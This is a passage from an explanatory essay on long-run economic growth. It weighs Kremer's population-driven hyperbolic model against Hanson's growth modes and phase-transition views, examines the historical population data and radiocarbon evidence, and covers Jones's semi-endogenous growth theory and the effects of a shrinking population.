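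Hanson fitted this formula to 54 estimates of world output since two million BC. With four terms, the average error is 1.8 percent, compared with 10 percent for the best-fitting hyperbola, which reaches infinity in 2004. In a second version, he combines two modes x and y as (x^a + y^a)^(1/a). Setting a = 1 gives the plain sum, a larger value makes the transition more abrupt, and a value near zero makes it very slow. With this version, three modes are enough for an average error of 1.7 percent.

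| Mode | Doubling time, plain sum | Largest term from | Doubling time, second version | Largest term from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2,000,000 BC | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BC |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BC | 909 years | 4856 BC |
| Unnamed | 58 years | 1730 | | |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 6.3 years | 2020 |

The change to farming looks like a real jump in these results. The value of *a* for this change is 2.4, which Hanson finds plausible because farmers and hunters competed for the same land and labour. The industrial revolution looks much less like a jump. In the plain sum, Hanson needs a mode with a doubling time of 58 years, which he finds hard to interpret and which mainly slows the transition. In the second version, *a* is only 0.094, and industry does not overtake farming until 2020. So even a model designed for separate jumps represents the industrial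 revolution as a climb lasting centuries, which a hyperbola produces without an extra term.

Roodman objects that the formula, taken literally, implies that the beginnings of every revolution were present from the start. If industry had always doubled every 15 years, its output in the year 1000 would have been far less than a millionth of one person's. Hanson suggests that a new mode may become possible only once the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology, or that a larger economy has more chances to discover one. If so, size influences when the jumps happen, even if growth between them is steady, and part of Kremer's mechanism still holds.

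The account also does not make another acceleration unlikely. If the next transition resembles the earlier ones, the second version gives a new doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. *A note on historical economic growth*, on the blog Cold Takes, concludes that good evidence for separate modes would only somewhat weaken the case for explosive growth this century. The precision of Hanson's figures means little, though, because he extrapolates from at most three earlier transitions.

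### Education and fertility

Oded Galor and David Weil's 2000 article *Population, Technology, and Growth* explains the industrial transition through parents' decisions. In their model, parents divide their time between having more children and educating each child better. Education is worth more when technology changes quickly, because educated people cope better with new methods. Parents do not invest in education at all if technological progress is below a certain rate. Progress in turn depends on the population's size and level of education.

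While the population is small, progress is too slow to make education worthwhile, and families spend any gain in income on having more children. The population grows slowly, and progress gradually speeds up as it does. Eventually progress is fast enough that parents start educating their children. Educated children speed up progress, which makes education more valuable still, and the economy moves to a new steady state with fast progress and high levels of schooling. Families have more children at first because they are richer. Later they choose to have fewer, better educated children, and population growth falls.

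A gradual change in population therefore produces a sudden jump in growth. Population size triggers the jump, and education then accounts for most of it. If Galor and Weil are right, a sharp break around 1800 does not show that population was irrelevant.

### The industrial revolution as a phase transition

Ben Garfinkel's post *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) is the most thorough criticism of Kremer's evidence. It drew long replies from Roodman and the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Garfinkel compares the view that the forces behind growth stayed the same from the first farmers to the twentieth century with the view that they changed in a relatively brief "phase transition" around the industrial revolution, when some barrier fell or some new feedback began. He thinks we can't tell from the growth data which view is right, but leans towards the second for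 other reasons. He adds that, given newer estimates of how quickly ideas get harder to find, Kremer's model might not produce hyperbolic growth anyway.

One reason is geography. Britain produced a very large share of the key inventions of the industrial revolution. China had around thirty times as many people and was about as advanced, yet historians usually find negligible technological progress there in the same period. Kremer replies to such comparisons that ideas travel. That explains why a small country can be rich, but not why so many of the inventors were in one small country. Modern experience also shows how much factors other than population matter. For much of its history, South Korea's economy may have grown about ten times as fast as North Korea's, mainly because of different institutions. Perhaps every society before 1800 faced similar obstacles.

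Another reason is that earlier growth seems to have had different sources. Between about 200 and 1800, much of China's growth came from new crops, drained marshes, terraced hills and larger markets, and improved machines mattered much less. Pre-industrial economies also got nearly all their energy from plants, as food, fodder or firewood, which limited how much energy each person could use.

In Garfinkel's summary, the historian Robert Allen explains how a transition could start without more inventors. Expanding trade made English wages unusually high, and England had a lot of cheap coal. Machines that saved labour and burned coal therefore paid for themselves there, though they might not have elsewhere. Once people had built such machines and begun organised research, innovation kept itself going and spread to other countries.

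Population growth had already risen between 1500 and 1800, when coal hardly mattered, which counts against accounts that rely on coal. Garfinkel attributes much of that rise to trade and to the arrival of American crops. Potatoes and maize grew on land that was poor for rice or wheat, and by commonly cited figures China's population more than doubled in the eighteenth century. By one set of estimates, Chinese income per person fell by about a quarter between 1600 and 1840. If so, a rise in population growth is weak evidence of faster invention even in the Malthusian era, though one could also count the spread of the crops as a result of better ships.

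Christiano is not much troubled that Britain industrialised first, because a few centuries are noise at the scale of these models and China might well have industrialised within another 500 years. Garfinkel replies that economic historians are close to a consensus that China was not heading for an industrial revolution any time soon. Roodman's model allows for a lot of chance. Garfinkel recalls that growth takes off before the year 1 in about a quarter of its simulated histories. The continuous account can therefore accept that Britain's success depended on luck, but it is also hard to refute, because the model allows take-off at very different dates and there is only one actual history to test it against.

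### Where the old population figures come from

Most of the figures on both sides come from one book, McEvedy and Jones's 1978 *Atlas of World Population History*, which was Kremer's main source. Hanson's output series is based on Kremer's population figures for the farming era. Newberry, in *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history?*, traces several other series to the same book. The 2017 version of HYDE, a widely used Dutch database, is almost identical to the atlas until the mid-twentieth century. Agreement among these series therefore does not independently confirm any of them. Newberry sees two transitions in HYDE, around 10,000 BC and around 1700, but warns that they do not necessarily mean anything special happened then.

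In *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World* (2021; journal article 2023), the economic historian Timothy Guinnane examined how McEvedy and Jones got their numbers. He begins with their assurance that they hadn't pulled the figures out of the sky, which they qualified with "Well, not often." McEvedy was a psychiatrist who wrote historical atlases for general readers. He and Jones admitted that there was almost no evidence for Germany before the late Middle Ages and none for the Maghreb before the nineteenth century, but they gave figures for both.

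In some cases they worked backwards from the first census. In others they guessed how many people a given kind of economy could feed, or gave a country the same growth as its neighbours. In their figures, 35 percent of countries double in population between the years 1 and 1000, and Afghanistan has half as many people as Iran at every date before 1900. For England, where parish registers allow a check, their figures show the population growing by 0.26 percent a year between 1650 and 1700, but later research found that it shrank slightly.

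Guinnane also reran a study by Nathan Nunn and Nancy Qian, who had used the atlas to show that the potato raised population in the Old World after 1750. McEvedy and Jones report figures for only 12 African regions, which Nunn and Qian had divided into 47 countries, so countries from the same region have identical growth rates and add little information. With all the data, the estimated effect is 0.0325 (standard error 0.0116). Without the African countries that came from divided regions, it is 0.0296 (standard error 0.0172), and one can no longer rule out that the potato had no effect.

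The estimate hardly changes, and the main loss is in its apparent precision. When Guinnane drops such countries on every continent, the estimated effect rises to 0.0575 and is statistically significant. The original result therefore depends on how one treats Africa, but the exercise does not show that potatoes made no difference.

Kremer's regression avoids some of these problems because it uses world totals, which involve no divided regions and change little when rounded by a few million people. Circular reasoning is a more serious concern. McEvedy and Jones defended their low figure for the year 1 by saying that it fitted "the sort of exponentially rising curve that everyone agrees best describes mankind's population growth". Guinnane adds that their world totals agree with earlier ones largely by construction.

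The evidence is even thinner for earlier dates. As far as Garfinkel could tell, all of Kremer's estimates between 10,000 and 400 BC come from one speculative paragraph in a decades-old book. Newberry notes that McEvedy and Jones reasoned partly from the density of present-day gorillas for the time before 10,000 BC, though Kremer relied on Deevey for that period.

### How errors affect the test

Kremer knew that the old figures were rough, but argued that random errors work against his conclusion. A little algebra shows why. Let x₁ and x₂ be the logarithms of the true population at two dates T years apart, and let e₁ and e₂ be the errors in the estimates. The estimated growth rate is then

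(x₂ − x₁)/T + (e₂ − e₁)/T

and the regression compares it with the estimated initial size, x₁ + e₁. The error e₁ enters the two with opposite signs, so it makes small populations seem to grow faster than large ones. Kremer found the reverse despite this bias.

This defence holds when the errors at different dates are independent, but not when they come from drawing a smooth curve through the gaps, because the regression then mostly recovers the curve the compilers assumed. Guinnane says that McEvedy and Jones thought population grew at a constant rate until the late Middle Ages. That assumption would favour Hanson, since they could have put the steady growth within the farming era into the data themselves. But a figure for the year 1 that is too low favours Kremer, because it makes growth look slower before that date and faster after it.

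Another problem would remain even with perfect data. Garfinkel points out that if a population did not grow before 1700 and grew by 2 percent a year afterwards, a regression on the whole period would still find that growth rises with population size. Only data from before the industrial revolution can distinguish Kremer's explanation from a single jump.

A small error in the population figure for the year 1 can change the answer. Kremer's table has 4 million people in 10,000 BC, 170 million in the year 1 and 425 million in 1500. Suppose the first and last figures are correct and the middle one could be wrong by a factor of 1.5 in either direction. The last column below gives the exponent on population, Kremer's λ − sβ, for which a smooth curve passes through all three points.

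| Population in the year 1 | Yearly growth, 10,000 BC to year 1 | Yearly growth, year 1 to 1500 | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million (1.5 times lower) | 0.033% | 0.088% | 0.4 |
| 170 million (Kremer's figure) | 0.037% | 0.061% | 0.2 |
| 231 million | 0.041% | 0.041% | 0 |
| 255 million (1.5 times higher) | 0.042% | 0.034% | −0.1 |

If the population in the year 1 was 231 million, the acceleration disappears, and if it was 255 million, growth slows after that year. Halving or doubling the figure for 10,000 BC, which is itself a guess, changes the 231 million threshold only to 211 or 253 million.

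The same calculation gives the population that each exponent implies for the year 1. An exponent of 1, with growth exactly proportional to size, implies only 29 million people, so Kremer's figure would have to be almost six times too high. This makes an exponent of 1 implausible for the farming era, even with data this poor. An exponent of one half, which is about what Roodman found for population alone, implies 87 million and is harder to exclude, because Kremer's figure would only have to be off by a factor of two. Even an exact census would not settle the matter, because the year 1 came near the height of both the Roman and the Han empires, when the population may have been above its long-run trend.

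Garfinkel's regressions give a similar range. With data up to 1700, his confidence interval for the exponent runs from about −0.2 to 0.5. When he gives longer periods more weight, the exponent is significantly above zero for most end dates, but mainly because of the period from 10,000 to 5000 BC, when farming began. Without that period, it becomes significant only around the industrial revolution.

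### Arguments about the shape of the curve

Garfinkel tested the hypothesis that the economy's growth rate is proportional to its size. Roodman replied that this was the wrong hypothesis to test, since growth is hyperbolic if the growth rate rises with size raised to any exponent above zero, such as his own 0.55. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* estimates that doubling the size of the world economy multiplies the absolute amount of yearly growth by between 2.8 and 3.4, where exponential growth would double it. This corresponds to an exponent between 0.5 and 0.75, a range that includes Roodman's figure.

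Garfinkel accepted the criticism. He suggested that accurate data for 5000 BC to 1700 would be consistent with the hypothesis if the estimated exponent were not significantly below 0.5. His own interval ends at about 0.5, so the weaker version of the hypothesis barely meets that standard.

Christiano mainly objected that a model with three exponentials has more constants to adjust than a hyperbola, so it should fit better even if it is wrong. When he simulated growth that accelerated continuously with random shocks, he found that two unrelated curves joined together often fitted the results well. He also thought that three exponentials fit the data after 1500 terribly. Garfinkel answered that a phase transition need not look like a sum of exponentials while it is happening, and that both accounts were already meant to explain the rise after 1500.

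Extra parameters alone cannot account for Hanson's better fit. His plain sum has eight constants, and a hyperbola has two or three. If the 54 observations were independent, cutting the average error from 10 to 1.8 percent would easily justify five or six more constants under the usual statistical penalties. But Hanson's errors come in waves lasting 500 to 1,500 years, so the observations are not independent, and his hyperbola makes no allowance for shocks that alter later growth. A fair comparison would give both models the same kinds of shocks and measurement errors. Christiano expected the continuous model to fit better in such a comparison, but nobody in the exchange reported making one.

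Roodman is less sure that a single curve is enough. When he fitted his model to data from 10,000 BC to 1700, it gave only about a 10 percent chance of output as high as it was in 1820. He therefore finds it plausible that growth accelerates in episodes, although he knows of no simple set of equations that would produce them.

Part of the disagreement is about whether to measure time in years or in doublings of output. If accelerations tend to come after a certain number of doublings, the five centuries after 1500 provide about as much evidence as the ten thousand years before them, because output doubled many times in both periods. Six thousand years with few doublings and no acceleration are then unsurprising. If accelerations are equally likely in any century, those same six thousand years are strong evidence against continuous acceleration. Christiano takes the first view, and Garfinkel's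 regressions are closer to the second.

### Evidence from archaeology

Radiocarbon dates provide an alternative to McEvedy and Jones's population estimates. Larger populations leave more charcoal, bones and other datable remains, so the number of dated finds from each period is a rough guide to how many people lived then. Garfinkel looked at published graphs of these counts for several regions, including China. Most show short, steep rises that researchers often link to the start of intensive farming, followed by flat or falling numbers. Growth over the few thousand years around each rise was about as fast as the usual estimates of growth for the years 1 to 1500, which suggests that growth accelerated little between the two periods.

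He did no statistical analysis of these graphs, however, and gave a probability of about one in three that they are useless for this question. Christiano doubted that radiocarbon counts could track population when people were also changing how they lived and what they left behind. He thought only the series for China's population was informative by itself, and he considered it compatible with continuous acceleration once one allows for reasonable noise.

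*The Neolithic Demographic Transition in Europe* partly answers the doubt about radiocarbon by showing that the counts agree with the age structure of skeletons in cemeteries, which reflects birth rates. Farming brought major population growth in Europe, but collapses followed. *A Bayesian approach for fitting and comparing demographic growth models of radiocarbon dates* finds that the growth rate in Kyushu, in southern Japan, changed considerably about a century after the first evidence of rice farming. Both results fit a jump at the start of farming.

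Zahid, Robinson and Kelly (2016), in *Agriculture, population growth, and statistical analysis of the radiocarbon record*, found no such jump. They calculated from 7,900 radiocarbon dates that the foragers of Wyoming and Colorado grew in number by 0.041 percent a year between 13,000 and 6,000 years ago. European societies taking up farming grew at about the same long-run rate. This similarity counts against both Hanson's farming transition and Kremer's gradual acceleration. Zahid, Robinson and Kelly suggest that climate or human biology regulated growth everywhere.

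Their evidence is weaker than it looks. They chose the period in Wyoming and Colorado because growth there was clearly exponential, and the population then levelled off and declined for 3,000 years. The long-run rate is also extremely sensitive to births. By their calculation, a rise from 4.11 to 4.15 children per woman would double it. A modest acceleration could also easily go undetected in the data. At 0.04 percent a year, a population grows about sixteenfold in 7,000 years. A curve with an exponent of one half and the same start and end points would be lower than the exponential by a factor of about 1.6 halfway through. That is only slightly more than the scatter in the actual counts, which are within a factor of 1.5 of the exponential 90 percent of the time. With an exponent of 1, the gap would be more than a factor of two, so exact proportionality again fits worse.

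When Garfinkel wrote his post, Alex Lintz was preparing a much more rigorous analysis of the archaeological data, but he does not appear to have published any results. Other researchers have since run related tests. In *Positive feedbacks in deep-time transitions of human populations*, Lima, Gayo and colleagues (2024) studied radiocarbon counts from eight parts of the world. In nearly every period of expansion, growth sped up as the population increased and then slowed. These waves lasted 365 years on average and occurred among both foragers and farmers. Lima and colleagues conclude that the industrial revolution was another case of the same feedback between population and technology, with fossil fuels added.

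Their method produces part of this pattern. They smoothed the counts and picked out stretches of uninterrupted growth. Each stretch begins and ends with growth near zero, so the growth rate must rise and then fall in between, whatever the cause. Climate may also cause such waves. *Multicentennial cycles in continental demography synchronous with solar activity and climate stability* links booms and busts in Europe's population to changes in the sun and the climate. Repeated waves lasting a few centuries are weak evidence of whether average growth rose over several millennia.

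Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, returned to world totals and found a mixture of the two accounts. Until 1700, the equation that fits best is

growth rate of population = (1/T) × (1 + N/N_B)

where N is population, T is 2,800 years and N_B is 390 million people. Growth is therefore nearly constant while the population is small, and has only doubled by the time there are 390 million people. Around 1693, the constants change and growth becomes about four times as fast at the same population. A gradual acceleration is followed by a jump.

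Yakovenko attributes the jump to the industrial revolution and fossil fuels, although coal did not matter much until more than a century after it. The data before 1800 come from HYDE, so the steady early growth may also reflect the assumptions of McEvedy and Jones. Yakovenko finds steady growth until 3000 BC, but *Global population* fits similar compiled figures with one exponential stretch up to about 4800 BC, at 0.011 percent a year, and another up to about 800 BC, at 0.067 percent.

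### Evidence that could separate the two accounts

The most useful evidence would be population estimates for many dates between 5000 BC and 1500 that do not assume any particular growth curve. They would not have to be very precise. Over the whole farming era, exponents of zero and one half imply populations for the year 1 that differ by a factor of 2.7, so errors well below that would be small enough if there were enough dates to average out wars, epidemics and good harvests.

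Regions that took up farming at different times offer another test. If farming itself caused a jump, growth should rise in each region soon after farming arrives, regardless of population size, and then stay at the new level. If the number of inventors matters, growth should keep rising afterwards as the number of people in contact with one another increases. *A model of long-term population growth with an application to Central West Argentina* calls for such case studies to find out whether farming was a unique revolution or one of many innovations that set off similar waves of growth.

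Direct measures of technology, such as crop yields or the energy available per person, would avoid the problem that new crops can raise population without much invention. They would also capture progress that barely shows up in total output. Anton Howes, a historian of the industrial revolution, commented on Garfinkel's post that a large improvement in manufacturing in 1300 might hardly have affected total output, because most of the economy was agricultural.

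Hanson's account makes the more specific prediction that if a new mode begins as a small sector, that sector should already be growing at the new rate before the rest of the economy speeds up. Hanson points to scientific journals, whose number has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output still took around a century to double. The match with his industrial mode is suggestive, but he calls it weak evidence, and other measures of scientific activity doubled every 10 or 20 years. His account also requires smooth growth over two million years in what foragers could produce, and in *Testing My Growth Model*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, he concedes that data on that era are poor.

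## The view that population growth sets the pace of modern growth

Twentieth-century records are much better than those used in the dispute over ancient populations, and they include counts of researchers. These counts led Charles Jones to reject the first idea-based growth models. He argued that growth in a modern economy ultimately depends on growth in the number of people looking for ideas. American incomes have grown by 2 percent a year since 1950, but he attributes only 0.3 percentage points of that to population growth. He attributes most of the rest to changes that cannot continue forever, such as the spread of schooling.

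### Why Jones rejected the first models

In the models that Romer and others published around 1990, β is zero, so the growth rate of technology is proportional to the number of researchers. Jones (1995), in *Time Series Tests of Endogenous Growth Models*, compared this prediction with postwar data. The number of scientists and engineers working in research and development rose from under 200,000 in 1950 to almost a million by the late 1980s in the United States, and from about 120,000 in 1965 to over 400,000 in 1987 in Japan. According to the models, productivity growth should have risen about fivefold in the United States and more than threefold in Japan. Instead it showed no clear trend in the United States or Germany, and it fell in France and Japan.

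American growth had been steady for much longer than that. An economist in 1929 who fitted a constant growth rate to income per person since 1880 and used it to forecast income in 1987 would have overestimated it by about 5 percent. Growth varies so much from year to year that averages are imprecise, and Jones could not rule out a rise of as much as 1.9 percentage points between the period before 1929 and the period after 1950. Even a rise that large would only have doubled the growth rate.

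A single country may be the wrong unit for such a test because ideas cross borders. Jones replied that pooling the four countries would change nothing, since the number of researchers had risen steeply in all of them. Defenders of the models could also suppose that another trend had cancelled the effect of the extra researchers. That trend would have had to grow exponentially to offset them, and Jones could not easily think of one that might have.

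Jones's second paper of the same year, *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995), modified Romer's model. Firms still do research for profit, but β is above zero, so steady growth requires a growing number of researchers. Research subsidies can therefore raise the level of income but not its long-run growth rate, an implication that many growth theorists disliked. Jones thought it might fit the evidence, since nothing in a century of American history seemed to have changed the growth rate permanently.

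### Jones's accounts for the United States

To find out where past growth came from, Jones writes income per person as a product:

income per person = (K/Y)^(α/(1−α)) × h × e × (1 − s) × M × A

K/Y is the ratio of capital to output, and α is capital's share of income. h is the skill level of the average worker, and e is the share of the population in work. s is now the share of workers who do research, so 1 − s is the share who make goods. M measures how well the economy allocates people and capital, with 1 as the best value. A is still the technology level. When growth is steady, A is proportional to the number of researchers raised to the power γ, which combines λ, β and the importance of ideas in production. Jones sets γ at one third.

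Because the factors multiply, their growth rates add up:

| Source | Points of yearly growth | Basis for the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Capital relative to output | 0 | The ratio has hardly changed |
| Education | 0.5 | Schooling rose by almost a year per decade, and each year raises productivity by 5 to 7 percent |
| Employment | 0.2 | The share of people in work rose from about 55 to 62 percent, mainly because more women took jobs |
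| Better allocation of talent | 0.3 | Discrimination against women and Black Americans declined |
| Research intensity | 0.7 | The remainder |
| Population | 0.3 | The labour force grew by 1 percent a year, multiplied by γ |
| Total | 2.0 | |

The share making goods, 1 − s, has no row because so few people do research that it has stayed close to 1.

Jones calls this a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and some entries are much better supported than others. The figure for talent comes from his work with Chang-Tai Hsieh, Erik Hurst and Peter Klenow covering 1960 to 2010. Mark Bils, Klenow and Cian Ruane found that allocation within American manufacturing got worse, although measurement error may explain at least two thirds of the decline.

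Jones calculates the contribution of research intensity as what remains after the other rows are filled in. For it to contribute 0.7 points, the share of workers in research must have grown by 2 percent a year. Direct counts show a roughly similar rate. Jones (2002) reports that the share of American workers in research and development tripled between 1950 and 1993, or about 2.6 percent a year. These counts leave out much of the effort of starting new firms, and it is unclear how much foreign research to add. The division between the last two rows also depends on γ. If γ were one half, population and research intensity would contribute half a point each.

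On Jones's figures, population growth accounts for about a sixth of the total, which he rounds to 20 percent. In the long run it has to account for all of it, because every other source has a ceiling. Americans born in the 1880s had about 7 years of schooling and those born in the 1970s almost 14, but more recent cohorts seem to have slightly less. Time in school cannot exceed a lifetime, the shares of people in work and in research cannot exceed 100 percent, and M cannot rise above 1. Once these sources run out, only γ times population growth remains, or about 0.3 percent a year. Incomes would then double every 210 years instead of every 35.

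The accounts show that these sources cannot sustain growth at the recent rate for ever, but they do not show when growth will slow, and it may not be soon. Fewer than 10 million of the world's more than 7 billion people do research. If that share rose by 2 percent a year, it would take 115 years to increase tenfold, and it would still be below 2 percent. Jones also allows that the accounts may overstate the temporary part of growth. For instance, schooling may have replaced learning at work, in which case people are not spending more of their lives acquiring skills than they did in 1900.

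One source of growth, the rising number of researchers, may already be weakening. The number of American researchers grew by 3.4 percent a year from 1981 to 2003, but by only 2.1 percent from 2003 to 2018. In the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, the growth rate fell from 4.1 to 2.8 percent. Adding China and Russia shrinks the slowdown, with the rate falling only from 3.2 to 3.0 percent. How much weight Chinese researchers should get depends on how much of their work was new to the world rather than catching up, and Jones leaves that question open.

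### Whose population counts

Because ideas cross borders, the relevant population in the theory is that of all the countries that create and share ideas, which may eventually be the whole world. The theory therefore does not imply that countries with faster population growth get richer faster. A country whose own population is shrinking can keep getting richer if research continues to expand elsewhere.

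For the same reason, the population row in Jones's accounts is only a proxy. He uses the growth of the American labour force, although Americans also benefit from research done in Germany, Japan and China.

### More people, more products

A constant growth rate and a rising number of researchers are also compatible with β = 0 if the additional researchers work on additional products. The later fully endogenous models use this idea. Young's *Growth without Scale Effects* (1998) introduced them, and Pietro Peretto, Peter Howitt and others developed them. If the number of products rises in proportion to the population, growth depends on the share of resources that a society devotes to research, which governments can influence.

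Howitt and Joonkyung Ha give economic reasons for both parts of this argument. A larger population contains more people who might enter an industry with a new product, so the number of products grows with population. They accept that each improvement becomes more expensive as technology becomes more complex, but argue that a richer economy can offset this because it has more capital and more productive workers to put into research. On this view, the best measure of research effort is research spending as a share of GDP.

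Jones put the rival models into one equation. Let P be the population, let the number of product lines be P^b, and let s be the share of people in research. Each line then has sP^(1−b) researchers, and if λ is 1,

growth rate within each line = δ × s × P^(1−b) / A^β

A constant share s produces constant growth regardless of population only if b is exactly 1 and β is exactly 0. Jones has called this a double knife-edge, since the first idea-based models needed only the second condition. Population still matters in the models that need both, because a greater variety of products makes people better off. Three of the papers Jones reviewed have "growth without scale effects" in their titles, but in all three a larger population has a higher income per person.

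The knife-edge objection is strongest for the very distant future. If b were 0.9, doubling the population would raise the growth rate by only 7 percent, from 2 to 2.14 percent a year, which is too little to notice in the data. The fully endogenous models could therefore describe a century or two well even if their conditions hold only approximately. However, Jones cites evidence from several industries that β is not close to zero within individual product lines.

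### Statistical tests of the two theories

Ha and Howitt (2006), in *Accounting for Trends in Productivity and R&D*, used Jones's own method to argue against him. If steady productivity growth requires steady growth in the number of researchers, productivity growth should fall when the number of researchers grows more slowly. Between the early 1950s and 2000, growth in the number of researchers fell by more than two thirds in the five largest rich economies, while American productivity growth had no overall trend. The United States spent between 2.1 and 2.9 percent of GDP on research and development in every year from 1957 to 2000. The fully endogenous models predict this combination of a steady spending share and steady growth.

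Ha and Howitt then tested whether the series were cointegrated, that is, whether they stayed close to a fixed relation to each other as they rose over time. Semi-endogenous theory implies such a relation between productivity and the number of researchers, and the fully endogenous models imply one between research spending and GDP. Ha and Howitt found the second relation but not the first. They acknowledge that failing to find a relation does not show that there is none, and that fifty years may be too short if research affects productivity only after long delays.

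In a forecasting test, they fitted both theories to data up to 1980, 1985, 1990 or 1995 and then predicted productivity up to 2000. The semi-endogenous forecasts had an average error of 8.51, compared with 4.35 for the other theory's, because they kept predicting a slowdown that did not happen. This result depends heavily on the end date, since productivity growth had been rising for 25 years by 2000 but slowed again from about 2003. From 1953 to 2000, neither theory fitted the data much better than a straight line.

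The result also depends on what counts as research. Defence and space projects made up more than half of American research and development in some years. Without them, research spending rises as a share of GDP, and growth in the number of researchers no longer falls significantly. Ha and Howitt concede that these trends fit Jones's theory better, although their other two tests still support their own. They prefer to include military research because much of the modern computer and aircraft industries grew out of it.

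Herzer (2020), in *Semi-endogenous versus Schumpeterian growth models*, reviewed 17 studies that tested semi-endogenous models against the newer fully endogenous ones, which their supporters prefer to call Schumpeterian. Many of the studies supported the fully endogenous models, but Herzer found serious flaws in all 17. Some used patents to measure ideas. The American stock of patents grew so fast between 1980 and 2014 that output per worker should have risen by 4.3 percent a year, but it actually rose by 1.6 percent. Other studies interpolated across long gaps in the data. One had figures for the number of Indian researchers only every ten years between 1950 and 1990.

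Several studies also mistakenly take a positive link between growth and the share of income spent on research as support for fully endogenous models. Semi-endogenous models predict this link too, because in them a temporary rise in research spending raises growth for a while. Herzer's own tests use the number of researchers in the United States and 19 other OECD countries from 1980 to 2014, without interpolation. Researchers became a much larger share of the workforce over that period, while productivity growth showed no lasting increase. He finds strong evidence for semi-endogenous growth.

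Kruse-Andersen (2023), in *Testing R&D-Based Endogenous Growth Models*, similarly found that American data for 1953 to 2018 count against the fully endogenous models and support several alternatives, including the semi-endogenous one. An earlier working paper with the same title forecast that growth in output per worker would eventually fall to between zero and 1.1 percent a year.

Recent evidence is mixed. *R&D policy and Schumpeterian growth theory and evidence* finds that tax credits for research had long-lasting effects on growth in American manufacturing, which fits fully endogenous models better. However, direct subsidies had only short-lived effects, and a level effect can also last for decades if ideas get harder to find only slowly. Several tests that Herzer reviewed, with data ending between 2004 and 2010, favour the fully endogenous models, while Herzer's own tests and Kruse-Andersen's,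 with data running to 2014 and 2018, count against them. The results depend on the data and methods, so none of these tests is decisive.

### When the population shrinks

Jones's theory has its starkest implication if population falls. In many countries women already have too few children to keep the population constant, which takes slightly more than two each. From 2015 to 2020, women averaged 1.8 children in the United States, 1.7 in China, 1.4 in Japan and 1.3 in Italy. The world average was about 2.5 but falling.

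Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, supposes that population falls at a constant rate η for ever. Everybody makes goods and has ideas at the same time, so there is no separate research workforce, and there is no capital. If technology starts at A₀ and initially grows at rate g₀, the idea production function becomes

growth rate of A = g₀ × e^(−ληt) × (A/A₀)^(−β)

Progress now slows for two reasons. Ideas get harder to find, and there are fewer people to find them. The solution is

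A(t) = A₀ × [1 + (βg₀/λη) × (1 − e^(−ληt))]^(1/β)

As time passes, the exponential term shrinks to zero and technology approaches a ceiling of A₀ × (1 + βg₀/λη)^(1/β). Jones calls this the Empty Planet result, because living standards stagnate while the population dies out. With an initial growth rate of 1 percent and a population falling by 1 percent a year, incomes level off at 60 to 90 percent above today's, depending on λ and β. The fully endogenous model of Romer and others, in which β = 0, also has a ceiling, at 170 percent above today's income.

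The following figures show how far income per person rises above its present level. They come from the same equation, with β = 3, λ = 1, an initial growth rate of 1 percent and income proportional to technology.

| Population | After 50 years | After 100 years | After 200 years | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grows by 1% a year | 43% | 83% | 172% | No limit |
| Stays constant | 36% | 59% | 91% | No limit |
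| Shrinks by 1% a year | 30% | 43% | 53% | 59% |

For the first fifty years the difference is modest, since ideas get harder to find even with a constant or growing population. It becomes large only over centuries, and by then it depends mostly on the assumption that the decline is permanent. At 1 percent a year, 8 billion people would dwindle to about 360,000 in a thousand years. If the decline stopped at any point, income could again rise without limit, though ever more slowly. Jones mentions that it might stop because groups with many children, such as ultra-Orthodox Jews in Israel, make up a growing share of later generations.

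Capital per person does not keep rising when a population shrinks, even though the survivors inherit everyone else's machines and buildings. It would keep rising only if the population shrank faster than capital wore out, but populations shrink by perhaps 1 percent a year, while capital loses 3 to 5 percent of its value or more.

Jones also considers a version in which parents choose how many children to have. They may choose too few, because they ignore how their children's ideas would benefit others. A government that corrected this early enough could return the economy to lasting growth in both population and income. If it waited too long, even the best policy might not prevent stagnation.

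### Undiscovered talent and better education

The number of researchers can keep rising for a long time even as the population shrinks, if more people get the chance to do research. China and India each have more than a billion people, compared with about a billion in the United States, western Europe and Japan combined. Jones thinks the number of researchers could easily rise by a factor of 3 or even 7 as the world develops. If γ is one third, this would eventually raise incomes by 44 or 91 percent. If half of the gain arrived within a century, annual growth would be 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points higher, about as much as population growth has contributed since 1950.

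Women are another source of talent. They made up less than 3 percent of American inventors in 1976 and still less than 12 percent in 2016. Jean-Félix Brouillette estimates that removing the barriers they face could add up to 0.3 percentage points a year to American growth over the next century. Children from poor families are also less likely to become inventors than richer children with the same test scores, partly because they grow up knowing fewer inventors.

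These gains could postpone stagnation for generations but not prevent it. If the share of people in research immediately rose sevenfold in the table's shrinking population, incomes would level off at 180 percent above today's instead of 59 percent. Incomes could keep growing indefinitely only if some other source of research effort kept growing as the population fell. Jones names AI as one possibility.

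Another is that researchers might keep getting better. In a 1988 model by Robert Lucas, people's skills can grow exponentially for ever. Jones writes a more general version as

dh/dt = u × h^ψ − d × h

where h is a person's skill, u the share of time spent learning, and d the rate at which skills fade. If ψ is below 1, skill settles at a fixed level, and more time in school raises that level without making it grow for ever. Lucas needs ψ to be exactly 1. A child whose parents have twice as much skill as another child's would then have to learn twice as much in every hour of school. Jones sees almost no evidence for this. It would also imply that growth rates rose as schooling expanded during the twentieth century, which did not happen in the United States or elsewhere. So the better-educated researcher faces the same difficulty as the first idea-based models: lasting growth from a constant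 number of people requires one exponent to have exactly the right value.

### Progress per year and progress per life

In models like these, economists compare incomes at a given date. Kuruc (2024), in *Population, Ideas, and the Speed of History*, argues that this is the wrong comparison for judging whether a larger population makes people's lives better. Edmund Phelps once wrote that he would not halve the population of every past year, for fear of losing Mozart. Kuruc replies that halving it would be expected to delay a composer of Mozart's talent, but would also halve the number of people living in each year without his music, so on average as many people would live and die before hearing it.

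The same holds for technology. If λ is 1 and a constant share of people do research, the idea production function can be solved in terms of the number of person-years lived so far, i, instead of the date:

A = (A₀^β + βθi)^(1/β)

where θ is a constant for research productivity. Neither the date nor the size of the population appears in this equation. If a cure for a disease takes 800 billion person-years to find, 8 billion people find it in a century and 4 billion in two centuries. Either way, people live 800 billion years without it.

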